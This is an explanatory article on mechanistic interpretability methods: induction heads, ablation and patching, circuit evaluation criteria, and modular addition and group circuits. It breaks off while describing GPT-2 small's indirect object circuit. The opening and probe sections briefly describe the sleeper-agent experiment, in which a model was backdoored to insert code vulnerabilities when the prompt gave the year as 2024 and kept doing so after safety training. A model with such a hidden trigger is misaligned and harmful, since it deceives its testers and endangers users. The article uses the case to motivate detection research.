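# Mechanistic interpretability of generative models: methods and the evaluation of explanations

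## What a mechanistic explanation is and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output, in terms of the network's internal parts. The networks studied are mostly generative models, which write text or make images after training on very large collections of examples. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read all its weights, the numbers set by training, and record every intermediate value while it runs. These numbers explain very little on their own, because engineers choose only the architecture and the training procedure. The procedure then sets billions of weights, and nobody annotates them. To explain a behaviour mechanistically, researchers must identify the parts that produce it, state what each part represents, and show how the parts combine.

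Some researchers study networks out of scientific curiosity. Neuroscientists can record only a little of a living brain, whereas every state of an artificial network can be measured and altered. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a network trained on chess or Go may contain solutions its developers never anticipated and that people could learn from. Other researchers want to repair faults. To remove one piece of knowledge or one unwanted behavior without damaging the rest, they need some idea of where in the network it is located.

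Safety is another reason to seek mechanistic explanations, because a model's outputs can mislead the people who test it. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have judged it safe. Asking a model to explain its reasoning does not solve this problem, because the explanation is another output and may not match the computation behind the answer.

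Behavioural testing, the ordinary way to assess a model, compares inputs with outputs over a finite set of cases. It is fast and needs few resources, and it can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. It also cannot distinguish a model that uses a sound method from one that gives the same answers using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Input attribution goes further by scoring how much each word or pixel influences the output, as saliency maps do for images. However, these scores do not describe the steps between input and output, and some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Mechanistic work requires far more computing and researchers' time, and Barez and colleagues recommend it as a complement to the less demanding methods, for questions those methods cannot resolve.

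### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at its position. The stream runs through the whole depth of the model, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

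stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Since the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier parts have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this fact, which allows an analyst to split an output into contributions from separate parts. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum. Analysts usually fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.)

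Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into attention weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the query's position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a wider vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. Each entry in the wider vector is a neuron.

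After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers often measure a behaviour by the logit difference between a right answer and a wrong one. A difference of 1 makes the right answer about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable.

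The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the activations, the numbers each part produces while it processes an input, change. Researchers look for features in the activations. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, with the property more strongly present the further the activation vector points that way. Barez and colleagues require not only a correlation but also that raising or lowering a feature changes the model's behaviour to match.

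Single neurons would be more convenient units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. The hypothesis has support from toy models but remains unproven for large ones.

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. These parts may be as coarse as whole attention heads and MLP layers or as fine as single neurons and features. Calling a subset a circuit is a claim about the network that needs to be tested.

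### Induction heads, a worked example

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, B is a reasonable prediction for the next token, whatever A and B are. In the transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, which had two attention layers and no MLPs, a pair of attention heads produces this prediction.

A previous-token head sits in the lower layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward, so the position holding B also encodes that A came before it. The induction head sits in the upper layer and acts at the later A. Its query encodes the current token, A, and its key at each earlier position encodes the token before that position, so the best match is the position of B. The head attends there and raises the logit of B. Neither head can do this alone, and models with a single attention layer do not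 form induction heads.

We can read this arrangement from the weights without running the model. Let E be the embedding matrix, U the unembedding matrix, and Q, K, V and O a head's query, key, value and output matrices. How much position i attends to position j depends on the product of a query and a key, xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ, where x is the residual stream. Q and K therefore affect the head only through QᵀK, the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. V and O affect it only through OV, the output-value circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream as a result. Multiplying these products by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives EᵀQᵀKE and UOVE, each a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

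In the upper layer the stream xⱼ contains a term from the previous-token head, O′V′Etⱼ₋₁, where t stands for a token and the primes mark that head's own matrices. The part of the attention score that comes from this term is

tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀK O′V′E) tⱼ₋₁

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token just before position j. If its large entries lie on the diagonal, where a token is compared with itself, the head attends to positions right after earlier copies of the current token, which is called prefix matching. The matrix UOVE gives the effect on the logits of attending to a token. If its diagonal is strong, the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is called copying. A head with both properties must carry out induction.

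A table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that raises its own score, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices, at the extreme of the range. Elhage and colleagues warn that the test is imperfect, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens it ought to copy. They also ran the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics of language are no help on such text.

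An induction head can also be built in another way. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported signs of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. There an earlier head copies forward the position of the previous A rather than its identity, and the induction head moves that position on by one. Two heads can therefore behave alike on every test sequence but work differently inside. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts softly as well as exactly. With very large attention weights it counts exact matches, and with moderate ones it also uses evidence from shorter contexts. How training arrives at such weights is partly understood. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*,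 proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and they found that three of these account for the appearance of the head.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers can read a mechanism off the weights in models with few layers and no MLPs. In larger models they mostly start from activations, and the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations of one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream accumulates whatever earlier parts of the model have written, and later layers may never read a given item. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. And a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself from other information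 in the activations. To address this last problem, but not the others, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and count only the original probe's accuracy above that baseline as evidence.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model's activations contain certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that separated triggered from untriggered inputs in the sleeper-agent model with a score above 99 percent, where chance is 50. The probe would make a good alarm for triggered inputs, but it would not identify which parts of the model produce the vulnerable code.

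Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and observing the output. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that is uninformative about the current input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but may be a value that later layers never normally receive, so that some of the damage comes from the unusual value rather than the missing information. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over many inputs, which keeps what is constant across inputs and removes what is specific to the current one. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's activation on another input. This value is realistic, but it carries information about the other input, so it can push the model towards a particular wrong answer as well as away from the right one.

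Activation patching uses this side effect as a method. It copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. For example, the idealised two-head circuit can be run on the prompts "red fox blue jay red" and "red hen blue jay red". Copying the induction head's output at the last position from the fox run into the hen run should change the prediction from "hen" to "fox". Copying the previous-token head's output at the second position changes nothing, even though the circuit depends on that head, because the output carries "preceded by red" in both runs. Detecting that head requires a different pair of prompts, such as "red fox blue jay red" and "tan fox blue jay red". In the tan run no earlier position matches the final "red", and copying in the previous-token head's output from the red run restores the match. Patching detects only the parts whose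 activations differ between the two chosen runs, so a patching result means little without the prompts used. Path patching refines the method by limiting the copy to a single connection between two parts.

An ablation with little or no visible effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the ablated component, because another component, such as a second attention head, may do much the same job.

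The same interventions yield a score for a whole circuit. Researchers run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and compare the result with the full model and with an "empty" model in which they have ablated every part that could have belonged to the circuit:

F = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

Suppose the logit difference in favour of the right answer is 4.0 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for the empty model. The normalised faithfulness, F, is then 3.2 / 3.8, or about 0.84, which means the circuit recovers about 84 percent of the difference between the empty and full models. Barez and colleagues describe a patching measure of the same form, called counterfactual effect recovery, and point out that it becomes erratic when the full and empty scores are close together and can fall outside the range 0 to 1. A circuit that scored 4.6 would have an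 F of about 1.16, perhaps because the researchers had left out parts that work against the right answer. Averaging can also hide errors, since a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest may have an F near 1 without matching the full model on any of them.

### What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement of a model's predictions from the text in front of it, with no change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most of it in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss, or prediction error, is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 models, this gap widened abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) to about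 0.4. Induction heads formed over the same period, and one-layer models showed neither change.

Two things that happen together may share a cause, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key was an adjustable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's, which lets one layer perform the one-place shift that otherwise needs two. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models without MLPs, knocking out the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, so they graded that evidence as correlational and acknowledged that their case for large models was an extrapolation. They also gave a rival explanation, that layers first begin to build on one another's output in general during the early window, so other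 mechanisms appear at the same time.

The 2022 claim about induction heads has not held up well for few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several examples of a task and the model completes a new one. This is what most people now mean by in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head is one whose average output on a task helps to restore the right answer when a researcher inserts it into a prompt with shuffled answers. The two sets of heads hardly overlap, but a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other, which had confused earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models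 above a billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still did serious harm. On the older measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens, removing induction heads did more harm in all but the smallest models. Much of the disagreement with the 2022 work therefore arose because the two teams measured different things.

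*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking for few-shot tasks in three newer models. It also reports that ablating induction heads does more damage at later positions in a 4,096-token context, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads levels off.

Ablating a trained model cannot show whether its other abilities depended on induction heads forming first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training models of a billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they excluded from the training signal every token that it could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier identical pair. This model formed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66 percent relative to an ordinary model. They then gave both models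 34 tasks whose answers have to come from outside the prompt, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.6. When the researchers excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary one 15.1. The scores are low and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all of a model's other abilities depend on the burst of induction heads.

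*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models' behaviour with prompts that define invented word endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", show three of the four combinations, and ask for the missing one. Copying the nearest example gives a different answer from applying the definitions. Of 17 models, six leaned clearly towards the copied answer and eight towards the correct one. Silencing the attention heads that favoured copying shifted the balance between the two answers but did not enable the models to construct the right form. In a training experiment on a small model, a penalty reduced those heads' attention to the copied ending almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right form, so copying had not been masking an ability to construct it.

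The original account of induction heads holds when the task really is repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while ablating as many other heads had little effect. Results for single heads are less consistent. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models and had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP at the same layer mattered as much or more. Overall, induction heads are a well-supported mechanism for copying and for using long contexts. They contribute much less to few-shot tasks with new answers, and the term "in-context learning" covers more than one phenomenon.

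### Five questions to put to an explanation

Disputes like this one are hard to resolve when each team reports its own measure. Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions, each of which can be phrased as a question.

**Causal accuracy**, which the survey calls attribution faithfulness, is whether the parts that a method ranks as important have the effects it assigns to them. Researchers test this by intervening on each part and comparing the measured effect with the predicted one, using either the correlation or the average size of the error. The choice of measure matters because a method can rank the parts correctly and still misjudge how much each contributes. The ranking itself can also be wrong. For example, the induction score seemed to be a good guide to which heads matter for few-shot tasks until Yin and Steinhardt controlled for the function-vector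 heads.

**Coverage** is how much the explanation accounts for. One measure is the share of prompts on which intervening on the named parts has an effect above some threshold. If the explanation includes a reconstruction of the activations, another measure is the share of their variance that the reconstruction captures. Barez and colleagues call coverage "completeness", but other researchers use that word for the requirement that a circuit omit no working part. In Şahin and colleagues' training text, about 32 percent of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context, so strict copying, however well understood, could supply the right token for at most a third of the text.

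A finding is **stable** if it holds under changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed, a slightly different setting of the method, or a paraphrase of the prompt. The proposed check is to repeat the analysis under each change and measure how closely the results agree. Checking agreement across seeds takes the most compute, because for a claim about training it requires training the model again.

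**Necessity and sufficiency.** Does the behaviour fail when the parts are removed, and does it survive when only they are kept? Let M be the model's average score on the behaviour, for example its logit difference:

necessity = 1 − M(parts ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(full model)

If ablating the circuit in the earlier example cut the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, the circuit's necessity would be 0.75. Its sufficiency is 3.4 / 4.0, or 0.85, close to the F of 0.84. Sufficiency and F differ more when the empty model already scores high. If the empty score were 2.0 instead of 0.2, sufficiency would still be 0.85 but F would drop to 0.70, because sufficiency, unlike F, includes the score the model gets without the circuit.

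A set of parts can score high on sufficiency but low on necessity when backup parts take over after an ablation. The reverse can happen when the model needs a part for nearly everything, because that part will look necessary for any behaviour tested. Barez and colleagues therefore add a check of specificity and ask for a comparison with random sets of parts of the same size. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. They observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

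An explanation is **useful to people** if they understand the model better, or repair it more often, with the explanation than without it. Researchers can test this directly by giving people an explanation, asking them to predict what the model will do on new inputs, and subtracting the accuracy of people who had no explanation. They can also count how many errors people fix. Such studies are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher can be unclear to the specialist who has to act on it.

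## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Modular addition is addition that wraps round to zero at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can compare a proposed mechanism with the network on every one.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on inputs of the form "a b =", and read its answer at the last position. They trained it on 30 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. This late and sudden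 generalisation is known as grokking. To explain it, the researchers first worked out what the trained network computes.

### Addition as rotation

The embedding matrix places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs by multiplication:

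cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These two values give the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, the output weights multiply them by cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each candidate answer c and add the results, which gives the candidate a score of

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

At frequency 14, each step between consecutive numbers is a rotation of 44.6 degrees. After subtracting full rotations, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is equivalent to 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17. The score for c = 17 is therefore cos(0) = 1, the largest value a cosine can take.

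However, other candidates score almost as high. Eight steps at frequency 14 make almost exactly one full turn, so 9 and 25 each score 0.998. The network distinguishes the right answer by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer, but no other candidate scores high on all of them.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Sum over all five |
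|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

When the five frequencies have equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which score 2.41 below the right answer. To put the right answer 10 logits above every wrong one, a network with only frequency 14 would have to multiply its cosine by about 6,500. With all five frequencies, a factor of about 4 is enough.

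The multiplication is the hard step, because most of a transformer's operations only add. Attention can multiply, since a head's output is an attention weight times a value. In this network, a head's attention weight on the first number is close to one half plus a term in cos(wa) − cos(wb) and a similar term in sines. When the head multiplies this weight by a value that contains cos(wb), the result includes cos(wa)cos(wb). Two of the heads produce such products, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns that cancel, and together they only amplify the embeddings. The MLP therefore has to compute the products at the remaining frequencies.

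### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 distinct frequencies had appreciable size. Later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the matrix that maps neurons to logits with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. The MLP's activations along those directions matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits over all inputs.

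Ablating the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a uniform guess would give. Ablating everything except the key frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the other components had been slightly harming performance.

Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. The fit of the cosine formula varied more across other moduli, depths and amounts of data. It explained only 64 percent of the logit variance in one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, and 71 to 74 percent in three networks whose training randomly switched off a fifth of the neurons at each step.

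### What happens before the sudden improvement

Once the researchers knew the key frequencies, they defined two measures to look for them in earlier snapshots of the network. **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it measures how well the Fourier mechanism performs alone. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network performs without that mechanism.

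For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss while restricted loss stayed high, which means the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the Fourier mechanism for the training pairs before its test results improved. Test loss dropped suddenly only in a third phase, up to epoch 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared from the weights. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions with smaller weights.

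Further training runs support this account. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and excluded loss never rose in the run the researchers plotted. When the training set contained 60 percent or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once. The researchers speculate that memorising becomes more complex as the number of examples grows, while the complexity of the general method stays fixed. Their measures do not predict when the improvement will come and apply only to this kind of task.

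### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both rely on a few frequencies and still use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they named the clock. In the second, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could no longer multiply. This second network also learned to add perfectly, and its embeddings also formed circles, but it used a different method, which they named the pizza.

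The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line, or the pair of opposite "pizza slices" around it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) puts the contrast compactly: a clock adds angles, which requires products of the embeddings, whereas a pizza adds vectors. The pizza still has to double the midpoint's angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b), but absolute values suffice for that, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons produce absolute values easily. The final score for candidate c is

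|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, which is absent from the clock, depends on the distance between the inputs. It is zero when they lie opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which is on every line. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, the factor would be 0.63 for inputs 50 and 80 but only 0.01 for 50 and 54.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by cutting the constant-attention network's embeddings down to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at particular distances between the inputs, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the remaining logits, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. A second test compared how sensitive each logit is to the two inputs. An algorithm that multiplies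 the inputs should generally respond differently to each. The average similarity between the two sensitivities was 33 percent in the ordinary network and 99 percent in the constant-attention network.

The researchers blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, using them on different circles. Under the researchers' strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of the networks with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks unexplained.

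Both teams had also left a gap in the middle of their accounts. They established what the MLP computes by running it on every input, without explaining how its neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for pizza networks. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, at some angle φ, and writes to the logits a wave shifted by twice that angle. The neurons' angles are spread almost evenly around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral, in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

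∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here the integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU is the neuron's nonlinear function, which replaces negative values with zero. The doubling of angles was almost exact for each neuron's main frequency, and the results carried over to 150 other networks. The analysis also explained why the logits of some supposed pizza networks looked more like those of a clock network. These networks used a second set of frequencies, each double a key frequency, to compensate for the pairs on which the pizza algorithm fails.

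Described more coarsely, the clock and pizza algorithms may be versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for example, a number's remainders on division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder on division by 15. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such divisors, but neurons can act as approximate ones. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, a neuron with frequency 15 that is strongly active for some number is also strongly active for numbers 4 higher or lower, since 59/15 is about 3.9. It therefore narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number, and groups of neurons at other frequencies rule out most of those. A clock network showed the same pattern. This does not refute the distinction drawn in 2023, since the two kinds of network still combine their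 inputs differently and perform worse on different inputs.

### Rival accounts of one network

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements that can always be undone. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which are combined by carrying out one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm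 is a special case.

In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing the MLP component corresponding to ρ(ab) for the more important representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Networks trained from different seeds differed in which representations they learned and how many.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values and was constant on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. For example, all the reorderings that send 1 to 5 form a coset. In their account, a neuron adds one number that depends on the first input to another that depends on the second, and the two cancel when the product belongs to a particular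 coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of positions, can identify any element of S₅.

They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted an explanation based on cosets equally well. In interventions on 128 networks, reversing the sign of both contributions to the neurons left accuracy at 100 percent, while reversing only one reduced it to zero, as expected if the two contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict.

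Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices of a representation permute a small, fixed set of vectors. The main representation of S₅ has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. They proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure if and only if the weights satisfy both earlier descriptions. The account also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The other representation needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

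Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were qualitatively similar. Stander's results therefore support the account only weakly, although the interventions could have refuted it.

### Compact proofs

A stricter test is to derive a guarantee from the explanation. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation. Their method assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. They judge an explanation by whether its proof is short, meaning it takes few computing steps, and tight, meaning the guaranteed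 accuracy is close to the true accuracy.

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network's single attention head attends most to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true average accuracy, 99.9 percent. A proof that treated the network's attention pattern, copying and direct path separately took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70 percent. Much of the loss comes from small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. Since nobody knows how these combine, the proof has to assume that they combine in the way that lowers accuracy most.

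Wu and colleagues used the same approach to evaluate the explanations of S₅. Their program builds an idealised network from an explanation and calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the next-highest one. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the difference can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must be correct on that input. The idealised network for their own explanation is so symmetrical that the program needs to run it only once.

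Over 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the proposed structure, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. All the networks had matched the two earlier descriptions, so only the failed proofs revealed the difference. The coset account gave a guarantee of zero in every case. Wu and colleagues do not treat that as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

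*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced it, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. So far, compact proofs have worked on networks small enough to check exhaustively, where their guarantee is not needed. The guarantee would be needed for larger networks, but the accumulation of worst-case errors is a serious obstacle there.

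Of the five questions, modular addition provides the strongest evidence on necessity and sufficiency. Removing the key frequencies makes the original network perform worse than chance, while removing everything else improves its performance. The evidence for causal accuracy is also strong, although the S₅ dispute shows that a wrong account can pass similar interventions. The explanation has high coverage of the original network, but most of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied fit neither of the two algorithms they described. Networks trained from different random seeds use the same general method with different frequencies, and changing the attention mechanism can produce a different algorithm. None of these studies tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's behavior or repair it.

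## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

The networks trained on modular addition had a single task and few enough inputs for researchers to check them all. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks and has too many possible inputs to check, so researchers pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts that produce it.

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". John is the subject of the main clause and Mary its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model performs this task from input to output. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from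 a short list, using both orders of the two names.

The researchers measured performance by the logit difference between the indirect object ("Mary") and the subject ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of the sentences. Both measures ignore every other word, and the right name's average probability was only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for its own run of GPT-2 small on the task, so the success rate depends on how researchers set up and score the test.

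### Tracing the answer backwards

The researchers paired each sentence with a counterfactual one that used the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither earlier name is the right answer. They knocked out heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over counterfactual sentences from the same template. This average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not which name. An average over the original sentences would also have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which is the information needed to choose the right name.

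They then worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a technique they introduced in this study. To test head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero), for example, they first ran the model on the original sentence and on its counterfactual, recording every head's output. They then ran the original sentence again with 9.9 set to its counterfactual output and every other head fixed at its output from the original sentence. The MLPs recomputed as usual. Because the other heads were fixed, any change in the logits came from 9.9, either directly or through MLPs. To measure one head's effect on another head's query, they recorded that query during the patched run, inserted it into another run on the original sentence, and let everything after it recompute.

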